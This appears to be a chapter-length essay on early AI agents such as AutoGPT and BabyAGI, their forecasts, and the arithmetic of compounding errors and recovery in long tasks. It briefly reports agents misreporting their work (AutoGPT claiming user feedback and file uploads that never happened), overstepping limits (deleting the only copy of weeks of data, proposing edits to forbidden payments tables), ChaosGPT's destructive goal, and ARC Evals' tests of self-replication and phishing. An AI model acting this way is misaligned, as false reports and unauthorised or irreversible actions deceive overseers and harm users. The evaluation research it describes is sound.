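A user gave AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals. The program added a set of standing instructions, which the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2023) reproduces in a survey of early agents. The instructions list 20 commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running a Python program, starting another agent, sending a tweet and doing nothing. They also tell the model that its short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, that it should save anything important to a file immediately, and that it can't ask the user for help.

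Auto-GPT required GPT-4 to reply on each turn in a fixed format, with a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command. The software ran the command, stored the result, and sent the model its goals and instructions again with as much recent history as would fit. It kept older results in a database and retrieved those most similar to the current step. By default, users had to approve each command, but they could approve a hundred at once or switch to a continuous mode that needed no approval. The project's introductory page, *Auto-GPT*, warned that continuous mode might make the AI "run forever".

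OpenAI's Codex uses nearly the same loop, so the hobbyists had the basic design right. But GPT-4 didn't always follow the required format, and Weng notes that much of AutoGPT's code existed only to parse the model's replies.

### BabyAGI's list of tasks

BabyAGI worked from a to-do list. It first asked the model to do the task at the top. In a second request, it gave the model the objective, the completed task, the result and the remaining list, and asked for new tasks, according to KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023). In a third, it asked the model to put the list in order, and then the cycle began again. Nakajima told a journalist to imagine two copies of ChatGPT, one thinking up tasks and the other doing them (Fast Company Middle East).

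In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) reports that Nakajima's original version of BabyAGI didn't act on its own responses, although other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet. If the task was to phone a supplier, the original could only write text about phoning a supplier, and it would then use that text as the result in its next request.

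BabyAGI's default objective was to solve world hunger. When a reviewer for Tom's Hardware ran it, the early tasks included working with world governments and setting up food banks, which a program on a home computer could not do. The reviewer also asked for five Windows 11 tutorials. BabyAGI listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial. It then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered, and would probably have continued until the account ran out of credit.

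### A song list that never finished

In New Atlas' *The insane promise*, a reviewer describes a typical AutoGPT failure. The job was to find songs for a singalong and make sheets with their lyrics and chords. AutoGPT picked five songs, swapped one for another without mentioning it, and saved three in one file and the other two separately. The job was more or less done, but AutoGPT went back to look for more songs. It spent at least ten more steps browsing music websites without adding anything, until the reviewer stopped it.

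By then it had made 94 requests to OpenAI, costing about 45 cents in total. ChatGPT with a web-search add-on answered the same request almost immediately, although none of its links worked.

Half a cent per request seems too low for GPT-4. GPT-4 cost 3 cents for every 1,000 tokens it read, so half a cent would pay for about 160 tokens, fewer than AutoGPT's standing instructions contain. Many of the requests probably went to the cheaper GPT-3.5, which makes the run an imperfect test of GPT-4. Long runs on GPT-4 cost far more. If every step filled GPT-4's 8,000-token context window, the input alone would cost 24 cents a step, or $12 for a 50-step plan. New Atlas puts the cost of such a plan at $14.40, including the replies.

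The review doesn't include the model's written thoughts, but LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* has a full record of a smaller job on GPT-4. The user asked for a table of the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years ending in 2022. After one web search, GPT-4 wrote that the results didn't have what it needed and that it must read a web page instead, but then it issued another search command. Gemma made the same kind of mistake when it calculated which button to press and pressed a different one.

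On the third step it read the right Wikipedia page. It then wrote the same table to three files, adding a line to the third for 2020, when organisers cancelled the race. It displayed the table twice and finished. Each time it wrote a file, its stated thought was that it had the times and now needed to make a table, even after it had already made one. Its plan also included making sure there were no legal complications, a phrase from AutoGPT's standing instructions that had little relevance to marathon times.

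The agent completed the job in nine commands, except that its table lists only the men's winners. This kind of forgetting is more likely in a longer job. Early results no longer fit in the context window, and the database returns notes that resemble the current step, which may not include the note that the step is already finished.

AutoGPT also reported things that hadn't happened. In the Tom's Hardware tests, it planned to try out a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it reported that it had improved the text in response to their feedback, even though there were no users. While building a website, it wrote about its "successes" in uploading files to a server, although it had no login details and, as far as the reviewer knew, no way to upload anything. Its self-criticism came from the same model and used the same information, so it was unlikely to catch such errors.

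### The rise and fall of interest

Interest grew very fast. GitHub users can "star" a project, which is similar to bookmarking it. AutoGPT had 59,090 stars on April 14 and 67,717 the next day, according to the daily lists on TechGarden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023). It passed 100,000 on April 21, just over three weeks after its release. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* points out that this was more stars than the programming language Go had, and that BabyAGI had 12,000.

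Starring a project takes almost no effort and doesn't mean that anyone got useful work from the program. Richards' first demonstration was an AI meant to build and run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth", but most of what people posted was much more modest. One user shared a "whole website" that consisted of a contact form on a coloured background. In a more impressive case, the entrepreneur Joshua Browder reported that an agent with access to his finances had saved him $217.85, mostly by cancelling subscriptions and claiming a refund. New Atlas suspected that software from Browder's own company, DoNotPay, had done most of the work.

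By August 10, the course notes *Autonomous LLM agents* (2023) described the hype around projects like AutoGPT as already over. Investors stayed interested longer, and Richards' company raised $12 million that October. AutoGPT is still under development, but Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows that it gained only 826 GitHub stars in the 61 days to November 27, 2026, about a tenth of its gain on its peak day. More than half of its 188,200 stars date from its first 22 days.

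Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, somebody had used it to create ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity and gain power over the world. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about people. A user could give an agent a terrible goal in one sentence, but the agent lacked the competence to pursue it. These agents also did not accept every goal. According to Latent Space, Yudkowsky noted with approval that BabyAGI had refused to turn the world into paperclips.

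### Twelve tasks for four agents

ARC Evals ran a more careful test. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes how the group tested whether agents built on language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties, abilities it called autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent that could do all of this might be hard to shut down.

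*Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists the 12 tasks that the researchers gave four agents. Some were small, such as finding a password in a computer's files or looking up information on Wikipedia. Others were closer to dangerous behavior, such as targeted phishing (tricking a particular person into giving away a password), setting up the agent to restart automatically, and extending another language model's context window. Staff supervised every run and played the victim in the phishing task.

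The agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. ARC Evals argued that an agent would need to complete almost all 12 to be capable of replicating and adapting, so these agents fell far short.

The study tested only four agents, and a different scaffold might have done somewhat better. In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, a programmer who rebuilt the experiment spent two or three hours improving the instructions to help with some tasks, but still thought success on the last three very unlikely. Agents also failed at most ordinary errands on WebArena, a separate test from the same year that has them carry out tasks on working copies of websites. The best agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 10.59% of the time.

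ARC Evals expected that further training of existing models could produce much better agents, even if the training had nothing to do with replication. Over the next three years, this proved more accurate than most predictions about AutoGPT.

### Scoring the forecasts

Latent Space announced in April 2023 that "the fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents." That was wrong, at least in claiming that they had already arrived. Later in the same essay, Latent Space was much more cautious, comparing agents with self-driving cars in about 2015 and predicting that people would hand over control gradually during the following decade. Programmers have handed it over faster than that.

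*On AutoGPT*, a forum post from the same period, predicted rapid improvement and described the need to watch for loops as "easy enough to fix". Software can easily detect a repeated search, but it is harder to get the model to do something more useful instead, and agents were still getting stuck two years later.

In *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*, the software engineer Matt Rickard predicted in 2023 that complete autonomy wouldn't arrive for at least a decade. Nearly everything he listed as missing was infrastructure: safe places to run generated code, a system of permissions, software that could recover from crashes, and more services that programs could use directly. He also calculated that an agent making one 40-cent request every second during working hours would cost about $3 million a year.

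The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed step rate is far too high. AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build the Tom's Hardware website, or very roughly one step a minute. At that speed, Rickard's agent would cost about $50,000 a year, which is closer to a salary, and it couldn't be trusted to stop when the job was finished.

His ten-year forecast runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge if complete autonomy means replacing office workers in general. As a forecast about software, it already looks much too pessimistic. Agents were doing useful programming with limited supervision by 2025, and in 2026 a team of them produced the proof about fluid motion.

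In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. Coding agents were impressive, but nobody had produced an equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport also quoted Karpathy, who preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent".

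Newport was right about most office work, and Weil's examples show the failure fairly clearly, since booking a hotel room is a simple task. But Newport dates the success of Claude Code and Codex to earlier years. Both coding agents came out in 2025, so part of Altman's prediction came true on time, though only in software development. Newport also claimed that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees, only weeks before METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. A long time horizon on software tasks doesn't make a model an employee, but it was a poor time to expect progress to stall.

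### What the later agents had

Dan Chen read the code of several 2023 agents and, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, compared them to new consultants who were good at describing solutions and poor at carrying them out. One agent, planning a daughter's birthday party, began by trying to open a file of her preferences that didn't exist. Others tried to read a tweet, received an error because they weren't logged in, and got stuck. Chen suggested better web browsers, more tools and checks on each command, but thought that truly autonomous agents would also have to wait for better models.

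The models mattered more than the loop. METR later tested GPT-4 in its own scaffolds and still measured a time horizon of only about four minutes. Coding agents became useful after developers had trained models on multi-step tasks with checkable results. These models also had much larger context windows, so the record of their earlier steps stayed in context for longer.

Programming gave these agents a way to check whether their work was right, which AutoGPT's song search lacked. AutoGPT had commands for writing and running tests, but GPT-4 was poor at changing course after an unexpected result. Later models could read a failed test, look for the cause and try a different fix, often many times in one session.

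The optimists of April 2023 were therefore about two years early on software, and what they predicted still hasn't happened for most other work. In late 2026, three and a half years after Richards demonstrated an AI meant to start businesses and make its owner richer, Andon Labs gave the newest models much the same job, and all 15 of their businesses lost money.

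## How errors accumulate and why agents fail to recover

An agent has many chances to make a mistake in a long task, and a single mistake may ruin the result. It can therefore be good at every step and still fail most long tasks. A short calculation shows how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Some people have used it to argue that language models can never be reliable, and others to explain METR's time horizons. But in its simplest form the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, while real agents make mistakes that affect one another and can be corrected.

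### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Two steps in a row succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ. To find the length at which success falls to some rate *s*, set *p*ᵗ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

*t* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

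An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, since ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) is about 69. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. Sinha and colleagues, who derive this formula, point out the encouraging result that when per-step accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can finish. Going from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a test of single questions, but it takes the agent from 69 steps to 138.

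Real agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of them, the chance of a harmful error at each step falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The table shows how repair changes the 50% length and the chance of migrating all four hundred of the retailer's database tables, counting each database table as one step.

| Steps done right | Errors repaired | Harmful errors per step | 50% length | Chance of finishing 400 tables |
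|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 1% | 69 steps | 2% |
| 99% | 30% | 0.7% | 99 steps | 6% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps | 67% |
| 99.9% | none | 0.1% | 693 steps | 67% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 96% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten errors gets as far as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Repairs add little time. If each one took ten extra steps, they would add about 60 steps to a 693-step job.

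### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

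The essay *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics and questions the three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never get back on track. LeCun has called independence a strong assumption himself, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

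The assumption that errors are permanent looks the weakest now that models write out their reasoning, which often contains mistakes that the model later abandons. A reasoning model may produce 32,000 tokens before it answers. If a single bad token made the answer wrong, the model could get no more than about one token in 46,000 wrong and still answer correctly half the time.

LeCun could reply that a wrong turn of this kind never left the set of correct answers, because a good continuation still existed. The formula is then true almost by definition, but *e* covers only the mistakes that the model fails to repair, and nothing in the formula prevents training from making *e* very small. The same formula applies to a person writing a long report. The claim about a major redesign has held up worst, because METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to about twelve hours in three years,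 in models that still write one token at a time.

### Ord's half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to METR's results, using minutes of skilled human work instead of tokens. He suggested that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so METR's 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life.

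Ord suggested that a long task might be a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole, with little recovery from earlier mistakes. This would explain why an agent that can complete one day's work is less likely to complete two. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, so a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25.

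People didn't fit a constant hazard rate either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the result might come from mixing people of different ability in the data.

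In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

success = exp(−(*t* ÷ *c*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *c* sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference matters most at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 gives about seven seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

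A mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard seem to fall during a task, as if the agent were settling into the job, even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. An agent will complete 49% of one-hour tasks and 42% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 49% at one hour would give only 24% at two. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule it out, however precisely they are measured. They can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task either.

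Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent should be as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without a failure. Zhao found that for the leading models in METR's two data releases, two successes on the same task were typically about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long. This suggests that doubling a task's length more than doubles the risk. The result is fragile, because in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths METR had measured by timing people, rather than estimated. Even if the result is right, it may mean that agents perform worse as a task goes on, or only that long tasks are harder in ways that human working time doesn't capture.

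### Keeping a running total

Researchers need a task in which every step is equally easy to separate length from difficulty, and Sinha and colleagues built one. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alone" (46) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 46 and then −18. The list supplies all the knowledge the model needs and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so the model can only fail in execution.

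The first test used seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy on each turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models were also almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, and the errors came from having to do both while keeping a running total.

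Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the test went on, contrary to the assumption that *p* is constant. The growing text or the models' own earlier mistakes might have caused the drop. To find out which, the researchers rewrote each model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

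Both explanations were partly true. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and the more errors the history contained, the worse they became. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A natural explanation is that models are pretrained to predict text, and a page full of wrong sums is more likely than other pages to continue with another wrong sum.

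Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't eliminate self-conditioning. Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't reliably add more than a handful, but its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 at 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432.

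But a model can ignore its past mistakes without repairing them. If the total is wrong at turn 20 and the model adds every later number correctly, it scores perfectly on the later turns and still finishes with the wrong total. The researchers also told models to recheck their earlier work. Google's Gemma models did better at first, but the checking filled their context windows and their performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

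Hiding the older turns worked better because it removed the bad examples. This suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters. The retailer's agent couldn't safely do the same, because on Wednesday it still needs Monday's decision to store times in Greenwich time.

The test is artificial and gives the model no sign that it has made a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' records of failed runs on three agent tests that were more realistic. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating a mistake until the run failed. They admit that these judgments are subjective.

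### After the first mistake

Software projects and computer systems give an agent feedback at least some of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs. In 565 of them, agents fixed problems in real software; in 1,851, they did a variety of jobs by typing commands into a computer; and in 102, they analysed biological data. Human annotators looked for the first step in each run that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

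Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs with such a mistake. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When agents did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Recovery rates differed greatly between kinds of work. Agents recovered in 72% of the software runs that contained a mistake but in only 19% of the computer-use runs. There were about three times as many of these computer-use runs, so the 30.5% average mostly reflects them. As a rough illustration, if 1% of steps go wrong in both settings, the recovery formula gives an agent with these rates an even chance of finishing 247 steps of software work but only 85 steps of computer use.

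Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback agents get. In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time, but a failing test often exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the fix. In computer use, agents usually noticed their mistakes but had no comparable way to check whether a fix had worked. Noticing a mistake hardly improved recovery in either setting. In computer use, agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't, and in software engineering the two rates were equal.

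Agents may fail to recover because they respond to the errors they see and miss the earlier mistake that caused them. Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a program is installed, then keep rewriting the commands that fail without correcting that assumption.

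Mistakes also came in clusters. In software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A hard part of a task can produce several errors in a row, so this doesn't prove that each error caused the next. But two AI judges that classified the mistakes found more knock-on errors as runs went on. By the main judge's count, new mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

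Most failures were also hard to see from the end of the run, since the last step looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs. The researchers gave six leading models the whole record of the failed runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best scores were 27% for software and 32% for computer use, rising to about half when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct. An agent in the middle of a job has a harder problem, since it doesn't know that the run will fail.

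Rahman and colleagues got better results with Scout, a small model (4 billion parameters) trained to judge each step of a run. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on one set of computer tasks was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a single attempt. On a set of software tasks the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. This method doesn't repair a bad attempt, but it is useful when a task can easily be restarted.

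An agent can't recover from some mistakes by starting again. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of computation. It then finished the job, and the test scored the run as a success. An audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, 75% of them irreversible. For the retailer, one irreversible action could matter more than a hundred mistyped column names, but the recovery formula gives every error the same weight.

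The study appeared in September 2026, but its software and computer-use runs came from older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers treat the findings on recovery and on differences between fields as directional rather than as firm estimates. The newest agents may well recover more often than 30.5% of the time. The effect of feedback should change less with newer models, because it depends on the kind of work as well as on the model.

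### What is left of the simple model

Chen and colleagues call independent, compounding errors a useful null model, or baseline for comparison, not a confirmed law. The baseline can be far off, as it is for the computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues collected. About 11% of all steps were wrong, and the average run had 31 steps. If the errors had been independent, only about 3% of runs of that length would have had none. In fact, annotators marked no step as wrong in 55% of the runs, while the rest averaged seven or eight wrong steps. This is partly because the data mix strong and weak models, and easy and hard tasks. Even so, the average error rate doesn't describe either group of runs.

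Chen and colleagues describe a similar split elsewhere, where runs either go well or fail badly and there is no reliable way to predict which. Some failures may be detectable early, since one study they cite found measurable signs of strain in coding agents' runs before they failed.

An agent can also fail without making one decisive mistake. Annotators found no such mistake in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. Those failures built up from several weak decisions, so the agent had no single error to go back and fix.

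The chance of success at each step also falls as the work gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the same tasks came within a longer history of interaction, success fell below 10%, even though the agents still had the necessary information in their context windows. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In a similar study, software agents reread files and repeated commands that had already failed.

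Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in a more controlled way, by adding subtasks to jobs on websites, operating systems and databases and in a robot simulator. They collected over 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Success held steady or fell slowly over the first few added subtasks, then dropped sharply. With a constant error rate, it would have fallen fastest at the beginning and then leveled off. The sharp drop came after very few additions in web tasks and later in database tasks.

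The sharp drop doesn't by itself show that agents have a breaking point, because adding a subtask can add several steps and later subtasks may be harder. But some of the failures would be unlikely in a short task. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes removing an index from them, although the instruction is still in its context window.

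The simple formula is still a good guide to how much reliability a long task requires. Whatever the pattern of errors, an agent that works alone for hundreds of steps must leave very few errors unrepaired. The version of the formula that includes recovery also makes the rapid growth in time horizons less surprising, because two modest improvements multiply. Suppose an agent goes from 99% to 99.5% of steps done right, and from repairing 30% of its errors to repairing 65%. Its 50% length rises from 99 steps to about 396. To learn to repair errors, a model needs practice on tasks that reveal its mistakes, and developers provided very little of that practice for most of the period from 2020 to 2024.

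## Missing practice, memory and investment as explanations

Agents may have lagged so far behind what models knew because models lacked practice. Models may also have been unable to remember what they learned on a job, developers may have put too little effort into agents, or predicting text may not give a model a goal to keep pursuing. All four explanations fit the failures of 2023, so we can't use those failures to choose between them. But the explanations lead to different expectations for 2024 to 2026, when METR's time horizon grew from minutes to about twelve hours.

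| What was missing | Why agents failed | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Models had rarely acted and seen the result | Fast gains in code and mathematics, slow gains where success is hard to judge |
| Memory | Models lost what they learned on the job | A ceiling on long projects |
| Investment | Developers had spent little on agents | A burst of cheap gains, then a slowdown |
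| A stable goal | Text prediction never rewards persistence | Drift away from the goal, even by agents that can do each step |

### How a model learns from attempts

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs, and starts with a software project that has a known bug and a set of tests that fail because of it. The model makes eight separate attempts. In each one, it reads files, edits code and runs commands until it signals that it has finished. A program then runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

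If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below it. In a common version of the method, the training software adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these differences, making the choices in successful attempts slightly more likely and those in failed attempts slightly less likely. It then moves on to the next bug and continues through many thousands of tasks.

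If the successful attempts tended to include rerunning the tests after each edit, the model will do that more often, without anyone having to show it how to fix anything. This gives it practice in noticing and repairing its own mistakes, a process that web text rarely shows.

The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. When all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Karpathy's early web agent clicked more or less at random and almost never had a success to learn from.

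Some of the better evidence that practice matters comes from two models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on one base model but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, R1 could add far more numbers in one reply than V3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because R1 also wrote out its reasoning and V3 did not. But differences in pretraining data can't explain the result.

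### Why a three-day task teaches so little

An attempt to fix a small bug may take minutes. The retailer's database migration takes far longer and produces a single score at the end. If the shop works on Wednesday evening, training encourages every choice the agent made, including a careless one that happened to do no harm. If it doesn't, training discourages hundreds of good choices along with the bad one. These training errors average out only over many attempts, and the attempts are slow. In 30 days, a developer can run 4,320 consecutive rounds of ten-minute attempts, but only ten rounds of three-day attempts. Running more attempts in parallel makes each round more informative but no shorter.

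The SWE-bench score may also overstate what models can do. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that many solutions counted as correct passed because of weak tests or leaked answers.

Toby Ord put numbers on the problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). If a model passes with probability *p*, the result carries this much information:

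bits = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is one bit when *p* is a half, but only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, because the result is then easy to predict. A developer who wants to raise reliability from 99% to 99.9% therefore gets very little information from each attempt.

Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem may take 10,000 tokens and provides at most one bit. An attempt at one of the longer tasks in METR's suite may take a million tokens and still provides at most one bit, so training on such a task provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation.

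Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that models may learn less from either kind of training. Much of the information in pretraining data is also worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. Developers can also score partial success, for example by counting how many of the retailer's four hundred tables arrived intact. Chen and colleagues found researchers throughout the field similarly replacing a single final result with judgments of individual steps.

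Reinforcement learning clearly worked despite these numbers. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills very well but adds little breadth. Google DeepMind, for example, trained an agent that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining improved models in thousands of areas that nobody had targeted, and Ord expects fewer such unplanned improvements from reinforcement learning.

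### Cotra's price for slow feedback

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, had already treated slow feedback as a cost. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", which is roughly the work a person would do in a second. *H*, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. The rest of the formula gives the number of these periods needed to train a model with *P* parameters. Training compute is proportional to *H*, so if feedback takes ten times as long, training takes ten times as much compute.

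One of Cotra's examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. It takes about an hour of play to see how well someone is learning, so *H* is 3,600. Training a model with 3 billion parameters, performing 10¹¹ operations per second, would take about 65 billion hours of play. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at the price Cotra assumed. By the same formula, training a skill that could be judged in one second would cost about $56,000, and one that took 24 hours to judge would cost $4.8 billion.

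Cotra thought any horizon from a second to several years was plausible for the economy-transforming system, and the median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

Cotra also listed ways to avoid the cost. People could reward steps that they expect to pay off later, as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers could train models on short pieces of reasoning and chain the pieces together, or reward a coding model for passing tests, possibly including tests the model had written. Developers later did all of these things. They also gave models most of their training at the shortest horizon, a single token, and added longer tasks afterwards. Cotra had expected that to help, since much of a customer-service model's training would go into learning English.

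So nobody has had to train a model from scratch on tasks that last for days. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the available compute also grew faster than Cotra forecast. The underlying idea still looks right, because agents improved fastest at work that gives quick feedback.

### Fast progress where checking is cheap

In early 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to measure how much difference easy checking makes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026) concerns software tasks that a computer can check quickly and that need no new ideas. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but raised the estimate to about 20 times and thought well over 100 times was plausible.

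Greenblatt based this partly on experiments, in which he spent an hour or two writing guidance and then left agents to work almost alone on two large software projects. They completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on each, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task whose starting point was already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which deserved more time.

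The agents did well on the software because they could write tests and keep improving the program until it passed more of them. A bad decision rarely ruined the job, since a later test would expose it. Easy checking therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the agent is working.

That makes the result harder to interpret. A commenter argued that the projects were easy mainly because they split into small pieces. A large team whose members each worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole project could also pick a failing test, see how the original program behaved, and fix the new one to match. If so, the agents' real horizon was a few days or a week, and reinforcement learning explains less of their success. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but added that even agents with a one-week horizon in this sense might speed up AI research a great deal.

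The other half of the prediction is slow progress where success is hard to judge. Greenblatt found that taste and judgment were improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities, and the models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks in November 2026 also suggest slow progress there.

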